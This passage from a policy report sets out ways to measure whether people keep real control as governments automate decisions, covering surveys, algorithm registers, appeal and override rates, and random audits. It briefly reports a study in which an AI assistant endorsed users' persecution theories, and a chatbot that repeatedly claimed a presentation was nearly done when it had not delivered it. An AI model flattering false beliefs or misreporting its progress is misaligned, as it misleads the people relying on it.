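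Their questionnaire also asks why people act as they do. A woman may look for paid work because someone forces her to, because she fears what others will think, or because she considers it important herself. Researchers can combine the answers into an index that is higher when people act for their own reasons and lower when they act under pressure. It would also be useful to ask this of benefits caseworkers who use decision software. A caseworker who follows the software because she finds its advice sound has more agency than one who follows it because she fears blame for departing from it, even if both override it equally often.

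The United Nations Development Programme has used simpler questions to compare countries. Its *Human Development Report 2023/2024* drew on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and found that about half of people worldwide felt they had little or no control over their lives. More than two thirds felt they had little influence on their government's decisions. Automation could move control over one's life and influence over government in opposite directions. For example, a quick online decision about benefits might help someone plan her life but leave her no way to question the rule behind it.

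Patil and Rovenskaya found no existing indicator that covered every type of agency they had identified. Many indicators presented as measures of people's ability to choose instead measure outcomes such as income or health. Patil and Rovenskaya tentatively suggest combining five existing measures to assess people's ability to affect social and political circumstances. These include V-Dem's participatory democracy component, a scale of people's belief in their own political influence, a question about satisfaction with one's freedom to choose what to do with one's life, and an index of conditions for entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurship index could improve even in a country whose citizens had no say.

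According to their review, even good measures of individual agency do not add up to a measure of collective agency. Suppose 70 of a town's 100 residents would join a campaign against an automated parking system if they expected at least 50 others to join. Each of them thinks only 20 would, so nobody starts. In a second town of 100, 70 people are equally willing, but they know about each other because they meet at a residents' association. A survey of willingness would find 70% in both towns, although only the second could mount a campaign.

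In *Neighborhoods and Violent Crime*, Sampson, Raudenbush and Earls (1997) measured the collective efficacy of 343 Chicago neighbourhoods, meaning each neighbourhood's cohesion together with its residents' readiness to act for the common good. They used interviews with 8,782 residents, who reported on their neighbours as well as themselves. Interviewers asked how likely neighbours were to step in if, for example, children were spraying graffiti or the local fire station faced budget cuts. They also asked whether people in the area trusted and helped each other. The researchers combined the answers into a score for each neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods with higher scores had less violence, even after the researchers controlled for poverty and other differences.

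The fire station question comes closest to measuring collective self-direction, because residents would have to influence a public decision. A survey could ask a similar question about software, such as how likely neighbours would be to organise if the council's system began refusing valid claims. The answers would still be opinions about what people might do. A neighbourhood can also keep order on its own streets well but have no influence on a national ministry.

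### Whose preferences become policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried to measure actual influence on the US federal government. They used 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favoured a proposed policy change. Gilens and his assistants estimated support for each proposal at different income levels, then searched news reports and government records to see whether the change happened within four years.

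Gilens and Page used the views of people on a median income to represent average citizens, and the views of people at the 90th percentile, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, to represent the economic elite. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side. They took logarithms so that the first group to join a side counted for much more (0.69) than the eleventh (0.09), then subtracted one side's total from the other's.

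Policy was more likely to change when average citizens wanted it to, but this could happen even if they had no influence, because average and affluent Americans often want the same things. The correlation between their preferences is 0.78. If the two groups agreed on 90 out of 100 proposals and the government always did what the affluent wanted, average citizens would get their way 90 times without having any influence. To separate the groups' effects, Gilens and Page used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each group's preferences while holding the others' constant.

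| Group | Estimated effect alone | Estimated effect with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The study became famous for the result in the first row, which shows that with the other groups neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens supported it. When support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance rose from 18% to 45%. The chance was 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a proposal and 47% when such groups strongly supported it. Enns recounts in *Sociological Science* that Gilens had reported a similar pattern in 2005, and that Gilens and Page have consistently replicated it.

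The estimates are less conclusive than they look. The standard error for average citizens is 0.08, so the data are compatible with an effect of up to about 0.19, a quarter of the estimate for the elite. The positions of all three groups together explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page suggest this may be partly because their measures are imperfect. People at the 90th income percentile are not very rich, and the study covered only a small fraction of interest groups.

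Critics reanalysed the same data. Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the regression could understate the influence of average citizens, and pointed out that when average citizens and the affluent disagreed, they won about equally often. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the middle and the rich were on opposite sides of only 185 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%. Enns (2015) argued that support for different policies tends to rise and fall together across income groups, so a government that followed the affluent would still do roughly what the middle wanted.

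Gilens replied to Enns in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that getting the policy you want because richer people happen to want it too is not democratic control. He replied to Bashir in *Simulating Representation* (2016) that the simulations did not resemble the real data closely enough. Counting majorities also has the weakness of treating 51% support like 80% support. And because most proposed changes fail, the side opposing a change has an advantage unrelated to its income.

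The critics make a good case that average citizens often get what they want, but citizens can get what they want while having little influence. By Pettit's standard, people who get their way only while the affluent agree with them are not in control. How much independent influence average citizens had remains uncertain, but it was probably less than the affluent had, at least on the issues pollsters asked about.

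Collective self-direction was already unequal before governments used much AI, which could make a decline hard to detect. If Gilens and Page are right, the independent influence of average citizens was close to zero by 2002 and could hardly fall further. Any loss would appear first among affluent people and interest groups, because they have influence to lose. If the critics are right, ordinary citizens have more influence to lose than Gilens and Page found. Automation could also reduce inequality if it replaced officials who had favoured well-connected applicants.

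A new version of the study would need to record both whether the government adopted each proposal and whether its software then applied it. For Belmor, it would show that the government adopted the change the public wanted but the software did not apply it, because the supplier refused to count caring for a relative as work. The study would also need new survey questions, because existing data leave out most of the choices that system designers make. Pollsters ask about taxes and wars, but seldom about the income threshold in a benefits program.

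### What people do with chatbots

People also direct their affairs through many small decisions, and AI companies have detailed records of some of them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

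Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is scrub, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but be short of time and submit an AI-written public comment that misstates her position. The comment would also mislead the officials who read it, so one person's disempowerment can distort the public input that government receives.

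The researchers analysed conversations with an automated tool that protects users' privacy. They looked for the potential for each kind of harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Among severe cases, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, and it occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, the assistant endorsed elaborate theories that others were persecuting the user. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

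A rate per conversation is a poor measure of how many people are affected. At a rate of one in 1,000, someone who had three conversations a day would have about one affected conversation a year if these were spread evenly across users. If they were concentrated among vulnerable users, most people would have none and a few would have many. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and these signs were associated with a greater potential for harm.

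Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had sent feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly after May 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed. Users approved of conversations with this potential more often than average. A company that trained its models on such ratings could make the problem worse, and satisfaction surveys would not reveal it.

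The definition concerns what happens to a person in a particular situation, so it excludes any loss of skill that leaves their beliefs, judgments and actions intact. Sharma and colleagues compare such a loss to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once GPS is available. This omission is important when the definition is applied to government. By this standard, a caseworker who can no longer assess a claim without software has lost nothing while the software works, but her office has less of the expertise it may need if the software fails or the law changes.

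Users' own accounts are more positive. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most of the team worked for Google or Gemic, a research consultancy. Between April and June 2025, the researchers collected diaries, interviewed participants, and observed them at home and at work. Participants most often reported that AI had increased their ability to shape their lives.

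These gains mattered more to participants than accuracy did. An American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot said several times that it was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting it still had not delivered the presentation. She kept using it because she felt that AI had helped her fulfil more of her potential and leave a religious cult. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains. This may mean that AI helps those who need it most, or that people with nobody else to turn to are the most easily impressed.

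Beacock and colleagues found the fewest gains in what they call structural agency, the ability to navigate and shape complex institutions. In one example, a father in Singapore learned enough about autism to judge the clinicians treating his son. This made him better at dealing with a system, but not necessarily able to change it, and the category does not separate the two. A German participant described feeling powerless over what AI would do to society. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger feeling of agency may not bring real power or lasting ability. Their sample contained only daily users, so it left out anyone who had tried AI and given up in disappointment.

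### Why adoption figures are not enough

Counting how many people use AI is much easier than finding out what it does to them. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by the idea of gradual disempowerment, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. An online essay, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposed measures do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost control of their work or may simply be getting more done.

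The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the public sector. Suppose two councils have the same adoption rate, each using AI to draft 80% of its housing decisions. In one, officials use the time they save to visit applicants, and they rewrite drafts that get a family's circumstances wrong. In the other, managers have cut the staff by two thirds, and those who remain approve a draft every minute.

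The essay suggests interviewing the people who use AI in each setting and testing whether they can predict what a system will do. It says an artist, for example, has more power with a tool that realises a particular vision than with one that produces pictures to choose from. An organisation could detect rubber-stamping by sending reviewers cases they should reject and counting how many they approve. A commenter warns that such tests mainly find the failures their designers expect. They may also miss institutional problems, such as a manager who is slow to act on an error a reviewer correctly reported.

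Adoption figures are still useful for deciding where to look. An agency that uses no AI cannot have lost control to it, and a sudden rise in use tells researchers where to start interviewing. (Controlled experiments on whether people defer to machines can then test the explanations that the interviews suggest.)

### Detecting a gap between felt and actual control

People can feel more in control while losing it, or less in control while gaining it, partly because they judge their influence by different standards. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although China had no competitive national elections and Mexico did.

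King and colleagues also asked respondents to rate imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water, using vignettes much like those that V-Dem later gave its experts. Alison supported an opposition candidate who was about to win, while Moses could not vote and suffered in silence. Chinese respondents tended to rate such people as having more say than Mexican respondents did. Correcting for this difference moved Chinese respondents from 0.67 of a standard deviation above Mexicans of the same age, sex and education to 0.36 below them.

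In the simplest version of the correction, a respondent rates herself and two vignettes, and her corrected score is

(own rating − lower vignette) ÷ (higher vignette − lower vignette).

Suppose a benefits claimant gives herself 3 out of 5, Moses 1 and Alison 5. Her corrected score is (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.5. Four years after her benefits office automates, she still gives herself 3 and Alison 5, but gives Moses 2 because she has come to expect less from the government. Her corrected score falls to (3 − 2) ÷ (5 − 2), or about 0.33. The method assumes that she judges herself and the vignettes by the same standard, and that respondents understand the vignettes in the same way.

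Vignettes correct for differing standards but not for false beliefs. A claimant who wrongly thinks an official reads her appeals will overestimate her control over the decision, however carefully researchers adjust the scale. To detect such errors, researchers need an independent measure of how much control the same respondents have. They should also question those respondents every year, as a panel, because they cannot tell from a new sample each time whose perceived control has diverged from their actual control.

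Suppose researchers recruit claimants in 60 municipalities, half of which will automate their benefits offices after the first survey. Each year, respondents answer questions on internal and external efficacy, rate vignettes, and report any attempt to change a decision or a rule. With their consent, independent reviewers also recheck their files, including those of people who never complained, and record how many errors the office corrected within three months. The results might look like this:

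| Measure | Offices that automated | Other offices |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who feel they have a say, after vignette correction | 40% → 46% | 40% → 42% |
| Errors corrected within three months | 50% → 35% | 50% → 49% |

Felt influence rose by six points where offices automated and by two elsewhere, so automation appears to have added four. The share of errors corrected fell by 15 points where offices automated and by one elsewhere, a difference of 14. Claimants would feel better off while becoming less able to get mistakes corrected. This conclusion assumes that both groups of offices would have followed the same trend without automation, which is more plausible if the government staggers the rollout at random than if the best-run offices volunteer first.

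People who feel powerless may drop out of the panel, which would make the public look more confident than it is, and repeated questions about appeals may prompt some respondents to appeal. Recruiting some new people each year would help researchers detect both problems. The panel also needs enough respondents in each municipality to estimate collective efficacy there. Sampson and colleagues estimated it for neighbourhoods with an average of about 26 respondents each. Attempts to change a rule will be much rarer than attempts to correct a single decision, so the panel would need to run for several years and ask about campaigns that people considered but never started.

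## Administrative records: registers, overrides and appeals

Rechecking claimants' files, as the panel study would, is slow and expensive. Agencies already hold records of what their software decided, who objected and what happened next, and these records cover far more people than a survey can reach. To turn them into rates, a researcher needs the total number of public decisions that software takes or shapes. No national government appears to publish this number. The closest substitutes are registers of the tools that agencies use.

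### Counting tools and counting decisions

The United Kingdom introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. A public body fills in a template explaining what a tool does, why the body uses it and how it affects decisions, and the government publishes the record. According to *Public Sector* (Clark, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, this is mandatory for departments and for arm's-length bodies that serve or deal directly with the public. The duty covers tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact with people directly.

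In May 2025 the repository held 59 records. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025), a post on an official blog, reported that 53 of them had been added in the previous 12 months, so only six dated from the standard's first two and a half years. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, gave a total of 125. By August, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* had collected 136 records from 73 public bodies. Clark reported over 70 records in July 2025, but *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), another ministerial answer, gave the number as "over 36" that November, possibly because officials had reused an old figure.

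These counts more than doubled in 15 months, but much of the rise probably comes from departments catching up with their duty to publish, rather than from greater use of algorithms. The government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools it had identified by March of that year and excluded the public bodies attached to departments. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions for information that could, for example, harm law enforcement or help people game a process. When an MP asked in February 2026 about a register of AI systems across government, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, pointed to these records.

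In the United States, federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and the 2024 edition listed more than 1,700. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which contains the White House budget office's instructions, kept the annual update but does not cover AI in national security systems. The inventory is also limited to AI, so a program like Spain's BOSCO, which applied rules that people had written, might not appear in it.

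The Dutch algorithm register includes simpler rule-based programs. It opened in December 2022 with just over 100 entries and has since passed 1,000, although several municipalities may each register the same supplier's product. Australian agencies instead publish general statements about their AI. APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* (2026) reproduces the statement from the country's workplace regulator, which says its staff make all decisions about compliance and entitlements. The regulator keeps its register of individual AI uses internal, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

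Even a complete register would count tools, which vary widely in how many decisions they handle. Suppose a department registers three tools. One settles two million claims a year with no human review, and officials review the results of the other two, which handle 5,000 claims each. Two thirds of the department's tools have a human reviewer, but only about 0.5% of its decisions do. The department could make this visible by adding three numbers to each tool's record: how many decisions the tool contributed to in the past year, how many went against the person concerned, and how many an official reviewed.

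### Rights that leave a record

Challenges appear in the records only if people have some way to make them. In the European Union, an important source of rights to challenge automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the safeguards attached to the contract and consent exceptions, including the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. Public agencies will more often rely on a law that authorises the decision. That law has to provide its own safeguards, so the records of challenges will vary from one statute to the next.

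Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and European data protection authorities hold that a token human review does not take a decision outside the rule. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency that counts a decision as automated only when no person signed the final letter will therefore undercount its automated decisions. The court ruled in 2025 that organisations must also explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit that claim to a court or regulator.

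In the most expensive dispute under Article 22 so far, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were suspended. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed against the fine. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that Uber maintains that people are now involved in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

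The Dutch regulator's investigation of Uber began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that the authority has not published the number of drivers affected, so outsiders cannot tell what share of them the 171 were. The same group's complaints had already led to two other Dutch fines for different breaches, so a researcher would count three penalties but only one complaint file. The fine came eight years after the software blocked drivers in 2018, and those drivers receive none of the money.

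The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 with a looser one. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there have been allowed to let software alone make significant decisions, except those involving sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, as long as they provide safeguards. Under the new Article 22C, these include the right to make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. The change could produce better records, because an agency now has less to lose by admitting that a decision is automated. But Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written before the law passed, points out that ministers also gain the power to specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. If they change the definition, the official number of automated decisions could rise or fall sharply even if no office changes how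 it works.

Organisations can also misclassify their own decisions. The British data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports its conclusion that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions without realising it. Public bodies have similar trouble classifying their decisions. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), from London's office for technology in local government, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is legally "solely automated" and is also a legal duty in its own right. An agency can therefore have a legal interest in describing a cursory check as a real one.

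Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids part of this difficulty because it also applies when a person makes the final decision. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used to assess eligibility for essential public benefits, has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the chapter on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, but it did not propose changing the date for Article 86. Under that proposal, people would have a right to an explanation before agencies had to keep the logs needed for a good one. Requests under Article 86 will be useful evidence of how often people want reasons, but the article does not give them a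 right to a different decision.

### What Parliament's committee concluded about nominal review

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, and that gaps in the law will leave some of them without redress. It called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The government made no commitments by the deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

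*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Reviewers should have enough information and independence to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick is chief scientific adviser to the department responsible for the British transparency records, but was writing in a personal capacity. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and time to act on their view, and cites a 2022 review by Ben Green of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that such policies often assume people can carry out checks that, on the evidence, they cannot do reliably, and that this may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

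These conclusions limit what a register can show. A register may list "human review: yes" whether a caseworker reopens the file or clicks through 400 cases in a morning. Records of what happened to individual decisions are more informative.

### Five rates and how they mislead

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Notice rate | People who learn that software shaped a decision and how to challenge it ÷ people it affected | A letter that nobody can understand still counts |
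| Appeal rate | Appeals ÷ adverse decisions | It rises when appealing gets easier, even if decisions improve |
| Overturn rate | Appealed decisions that change ÷ appeals decided | Agencies may concede strong cases before a hearing, which removes them from the figures |
| Time to remedy | Time from the wrong decision until the person has the money or status due | Averages leave out people who are still waiting |
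| Rule-change rate | Successful appeals that lead to a change in the rule or program ÷ successful appeals | Some appeals correct one-off mistakes that need no new rule |

An average waiting time based only on completed cases can mislead because it leaves out people who are still waiting. Suppose 100 wrongly refused claimants appeal in January. Sixty get their money after two months, and the other 40 are still waiting at the end of the year. The average for completed cases is two months, and it would stay there if the agency never dealt with the rest. It is better to follow everyone who appealed in the same month and report the share paid by a fixed date, which here is 60% by the end of the year.

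Of these rates, the rule-change rate comes closest to measuring collective self-direction, because an appeal like the Spanish widow's can succeed without changing the program. Agencies seldom publish this rate. To calculate it, an agency would need to record why each appeal succeeded, whether the cause was in the program, and whether anybody then changed the program. It should also record whether staff searched for other people affected by the same fault. A tribunal that decides thousands of cases correctly may contribute little to a society's ability to revise its policies if nobody passes on what it has learned.

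### Two systems that publish appeals data

About half of the older Americans in Medicare, the public health insurance programme, belong to private Medicare Advantage plans that the government pays for. These plans require doctors to get approval before some treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found from data the plans reported that they decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million wholly or partly. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered.

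The 82% is the share of appealed refusals that the plans reversed. Multiplying it by the share of refusals that were appealed shows that the plans reversed about 9.6% of all their refusals. If everybody who did not appeal had been rightly refused, 9.6% would also be the error rate. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone refused, the error rate would be about 82%. The true rate could lie between these values or outside them, and the published figures are not enough to determine it. A reversal is not always proof of an error, since a doctor may have sent better paperwork the second time. The figures also combine refusals by software with refusals by people, so they cannot show whether automation has made matters worse.

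The National Health Service in England used computers to check claims for free prescriptions and dental treatment against databases of people entitled to them, and sent penalty notices to claimants it could not match. In *Investigation into penalty charge notices in healthcare* (2019), the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found that the NHS had sent 5.6 million notices since 2014 and later withdrawn about 1.7 million, or 30%, after confirming that the recipients had valid exemptions.

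The denominator here is every notice, including those that people paid or ignored, so at least about 30% of notices were mistaken. Some entitled people probably paid because the letter frightened them or they assumed the computer was right. The figure is also much more useful than an overturn rate. If a ministry publishes only the share of appeals that succeed, a researcher should also ask for the number of adverse decisions and calculate what share of them were overturned.

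### Why the overturn rate misses most errors

People choose whether to appeal, and those who do differ from those who don't, so the success rate of appeals can be far from the error rate across all refusals. In a hypothetical example, an agency refuses 100,000 claims in a year, 8,000 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly refused claimants, 10% appeal, and 90% of their appeals succeed. Of the rightly refused, 1% appeal, and 5% of their appeals succeed. About 45% of all appeals therefore succeed, although only 8% of refusals were wrong.

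| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 800 | 920 | 1,720 |
| Successful appeals | 720 | 46 | 766 |

The overturn rate is 766 ÷ 1,720, or about 45%, although only 8% of all the agency's refusals are wrong. A journalist who confused the two figures might report that nearly half of refusals are wrong. Appeals have corrected only 720 of the 8,000 errors, or 9%, yet a minister might cite the high overturn rate as evidence that the appeals system works. The other 7,280 people have gone without money that the law entitles them to, and the statistics don't record any of their refusals as mistakes.

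Changes in the overturn rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If the agency halves its errors to 4,000 and people appeal and win at the same rates as before, 408 of 1,360 appeals succeed, and the overturn rate falls to 30%. If instead the agency still makes 8,000 errors but claimants start using chatbots to write their appeals, the share who appeal might double to 20% among the wrongly refused and quadruple to 4% among the rightly refused. With each group's chance of winning unchanged, 1,624 of 5,280 appeals succeed, and the overturn rate is 31%. The result is almost the same in both cases, even though the agency became more accurate only in the first, and the share of errors it corrects rose only in the second, from 9% to 18%.

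Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Some of the additional appeals will come from people who had a good case but could never have written it down without a language model. Researchers who compare appeal rates from before and after about 2023 should not treat a rise as evidence that decisions got worse. If tribunals do not hire more staff, time to remedy will also lengthen, for reasons unrelated to the software under appeal.

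Suppose only half of wrongly refused claimants receive a notice they can understand, a fifth of those appeal, and 90% of the appeals succeed. Appeals then correct 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9% of the wrongful refusals. If the appeal panel made no mistakes, this would rise only to 10%. Sending everyone a clear notice could double it to 18%, if the additional people who understood it appealed at the same rate. An agency that tracks only its overturn rate would miss this reason to rewrite the notice.

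The average can also hide differences in whose wrong refusals get corrected. If 15% of better-off claimants and 5% of poorer ones appeal after a wrong refusal, and the two groups are equal in size, the overall appeal rate is still 10%. If 90% of appeals succeed in both groups, the agency corrects 13.5% of its wrong refusals in the first group and 4.5% in the second. By Philip Pettit's standard of equally shared control, this would be a serious failure even if the appeal panel treated both groups fairly.

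### Random re-audit

An agency can avoid the selection problem by choosing the cases itself, at random. Suppose it draws 1,000 of the 100,000 refusals and gives the files to experienced caseworkers who have not seen the original result. They should find about 80 wrong refusals. The margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the agency can be fairly confident that between 6.3% and 9.7% of all refusals are wrong, or 6,300 to 9,700 people.

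The agency can then compare its 766 successful appeals with the estimated 8,000 errors, which suggests that appeals corrected about 9.6% of them. This figure is slightly too high, because 46 of the successful appeals should have failed. The agency could correct for this by also auditing a sample of successful appeals. It still couldn't be sure of the exact share, but the comparison shows that a 45% overturn rate doesn't mean the agency corrects nearly half of its errors.

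The imaginary parliament's senior caseworkers used the same method, and so do real governments. In the US food assistance programme SNAP, states check separate random samples of households that receive benefits and households they have refused or cut off. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates fraud and error from random samples of benefit claims, mostly to measure overpayments and underpayments. A sample of people who receive a benefit cannot reveal wrongful refusals, which finance ministries have less motive to look for than overpayments. To measure contestability, an agency would have to sample refusals deliberately.

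Auditors make mistakes of their own, and these can add up when most decisions are right. Suppose they miss a tenth of the wrong refusals and fault 2% of the right ones. In the sample of 1,000 they would identify 72 of the 80 real errors and add about 18 false ones, for an apparent error rate of 9% instead of 8%. If a second team rechecks some of the files in more depth, the agency can estimate both kinds of mistake and subtract their effect:

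(apparent rate − rate of false alarms) ÷ (share of errors found − rate of false alarms).

Here that is (0.0904 − 0.02) ÷ (0.9 − 0.02), which gives back the true 8%.

A harder problem is that a file may contain only the information the software collects. If the program does not record whether an applicant cares for a relative, the auditor will find a complete and consistent file and agree with a wrong refusal. Telephoning some people in the sample would uncover such errors, although it costs more than reading files. Auditors also need to apply the law directly, because if they check cases against the program's specification, they will repeat every mistake its designers made in interpreting the statute. The audit therefore depends on caseworkers who can decide a claim without the software, and it gives a reason to keep employing them.

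### Reading the override rate

The override rate is easy to collect where an official reviews each recommendation before it takes effect, and managers like to cite it. A low rate is ambiguous, though. Two invented offices each receive 10,000 recommendations a year:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers change | 90 | 90 |
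| Right recommendations that reviewers change | 10 | 9 |
| Override rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Errors that reach claimants unchanged | 10 | 910 |

Reviewers in the first office are alert and seldom have anything to correct. Those in the second miss more than nine errors in ten. In general, the override rate equals *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that reviewers detect and change, and *f* is the share of right recommendations that they change by mistake. One number cannot determine three unknowns. A random re-audit can supply them, if the agency samples both accepted and changed recommendations. Among 500 accepted recommendations, auditors would expect to find about 46 errors in the second office and one at most in the first. (Planting known errors among a reviewer's cases is another way to estimate *d*.)

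People can keep agreeing with an automated system after its performance has declined, so a steady override rate could falsely reassure managers. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised laboratory study in which 48 physicians did not reliably override a failing AI, and only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that it had got worse.

A high override rate is also ambiguous. Officials may be correcting a bad system, or they may distrust a good one and replace its answers with their own prejudices. A rate of zero can mean that reviewers never needed to change a result or that they had no power to. In the BOSCO case, the supplier's employees had a rate of zero because they had no such power. Any published rate should therefore come with a statement of what reviewers are allowed to do.

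Some proposals treat overrides as proof that review is real. Hennis suggests that a reviewer should reach a different outcome from the system's "often enough to prove the route is real". This test would identify offices where reviewers never disagree with the system. But if regulators expected a minimum override rate, managers could meet it by asking staff to change a few decisions a week, and offices with few overrides would come under pressure to overrule correct recommendations.

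Colorado's rules on automated hiring decisions, which apply from January 2027, call for different evidence. They presume that a score or recommendation materially influenced the outcome if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains that an employer who wants to rebut this needs evidence of what other material the decision-maker considered, how much time they had, and whether they were free to reach a different conclusion. Public agencies could log the same facts for each reviewed decision. If reviewers in the second office spent an average of 40 seconds on each file and opened the supporting documents in one case out of 50, an auditor would have good reason to examine that office first, even before any claimant had appealed.

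## Experiments and skill tests: can people still judge for themselves

Time logs can show that a reviewer spent 40 seconds on a file, but not whether she could have found a mistake in it. Testing that requires giving her a case with a known answer and a wrong recommendation. Researchers have run experiments of this kind with civil servants, charity workers and army cadets. Most of them test whether people catch a machine's errors today. The best evidence on whether people will keep the skill to do so comes from doctors, programmers and accountants. An office can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, veteran caseworkers may know the rules thoroughly and still approve whatever the system recommends, while new recruits may check every recommendation but be unable to tell which are wrong.

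### Deferring to machines and to experts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), an early benchmark for public administration by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers after reading a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

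In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither selective adherence nor a greater tendency to follow the algorithm. They suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert.

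These results are only partly reassuring, because the experiments tested whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert, and participants may have trusted both too much. Trusting a faulty program can also affect more people than trusting a bad expert, since the program gives the same bad advice in every office that uses it. Agencies can look for selective adherence by checking whether reviewers correct the software's mistakes for some groups of claimants but not for others.

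### Caseworkers and a chatbot

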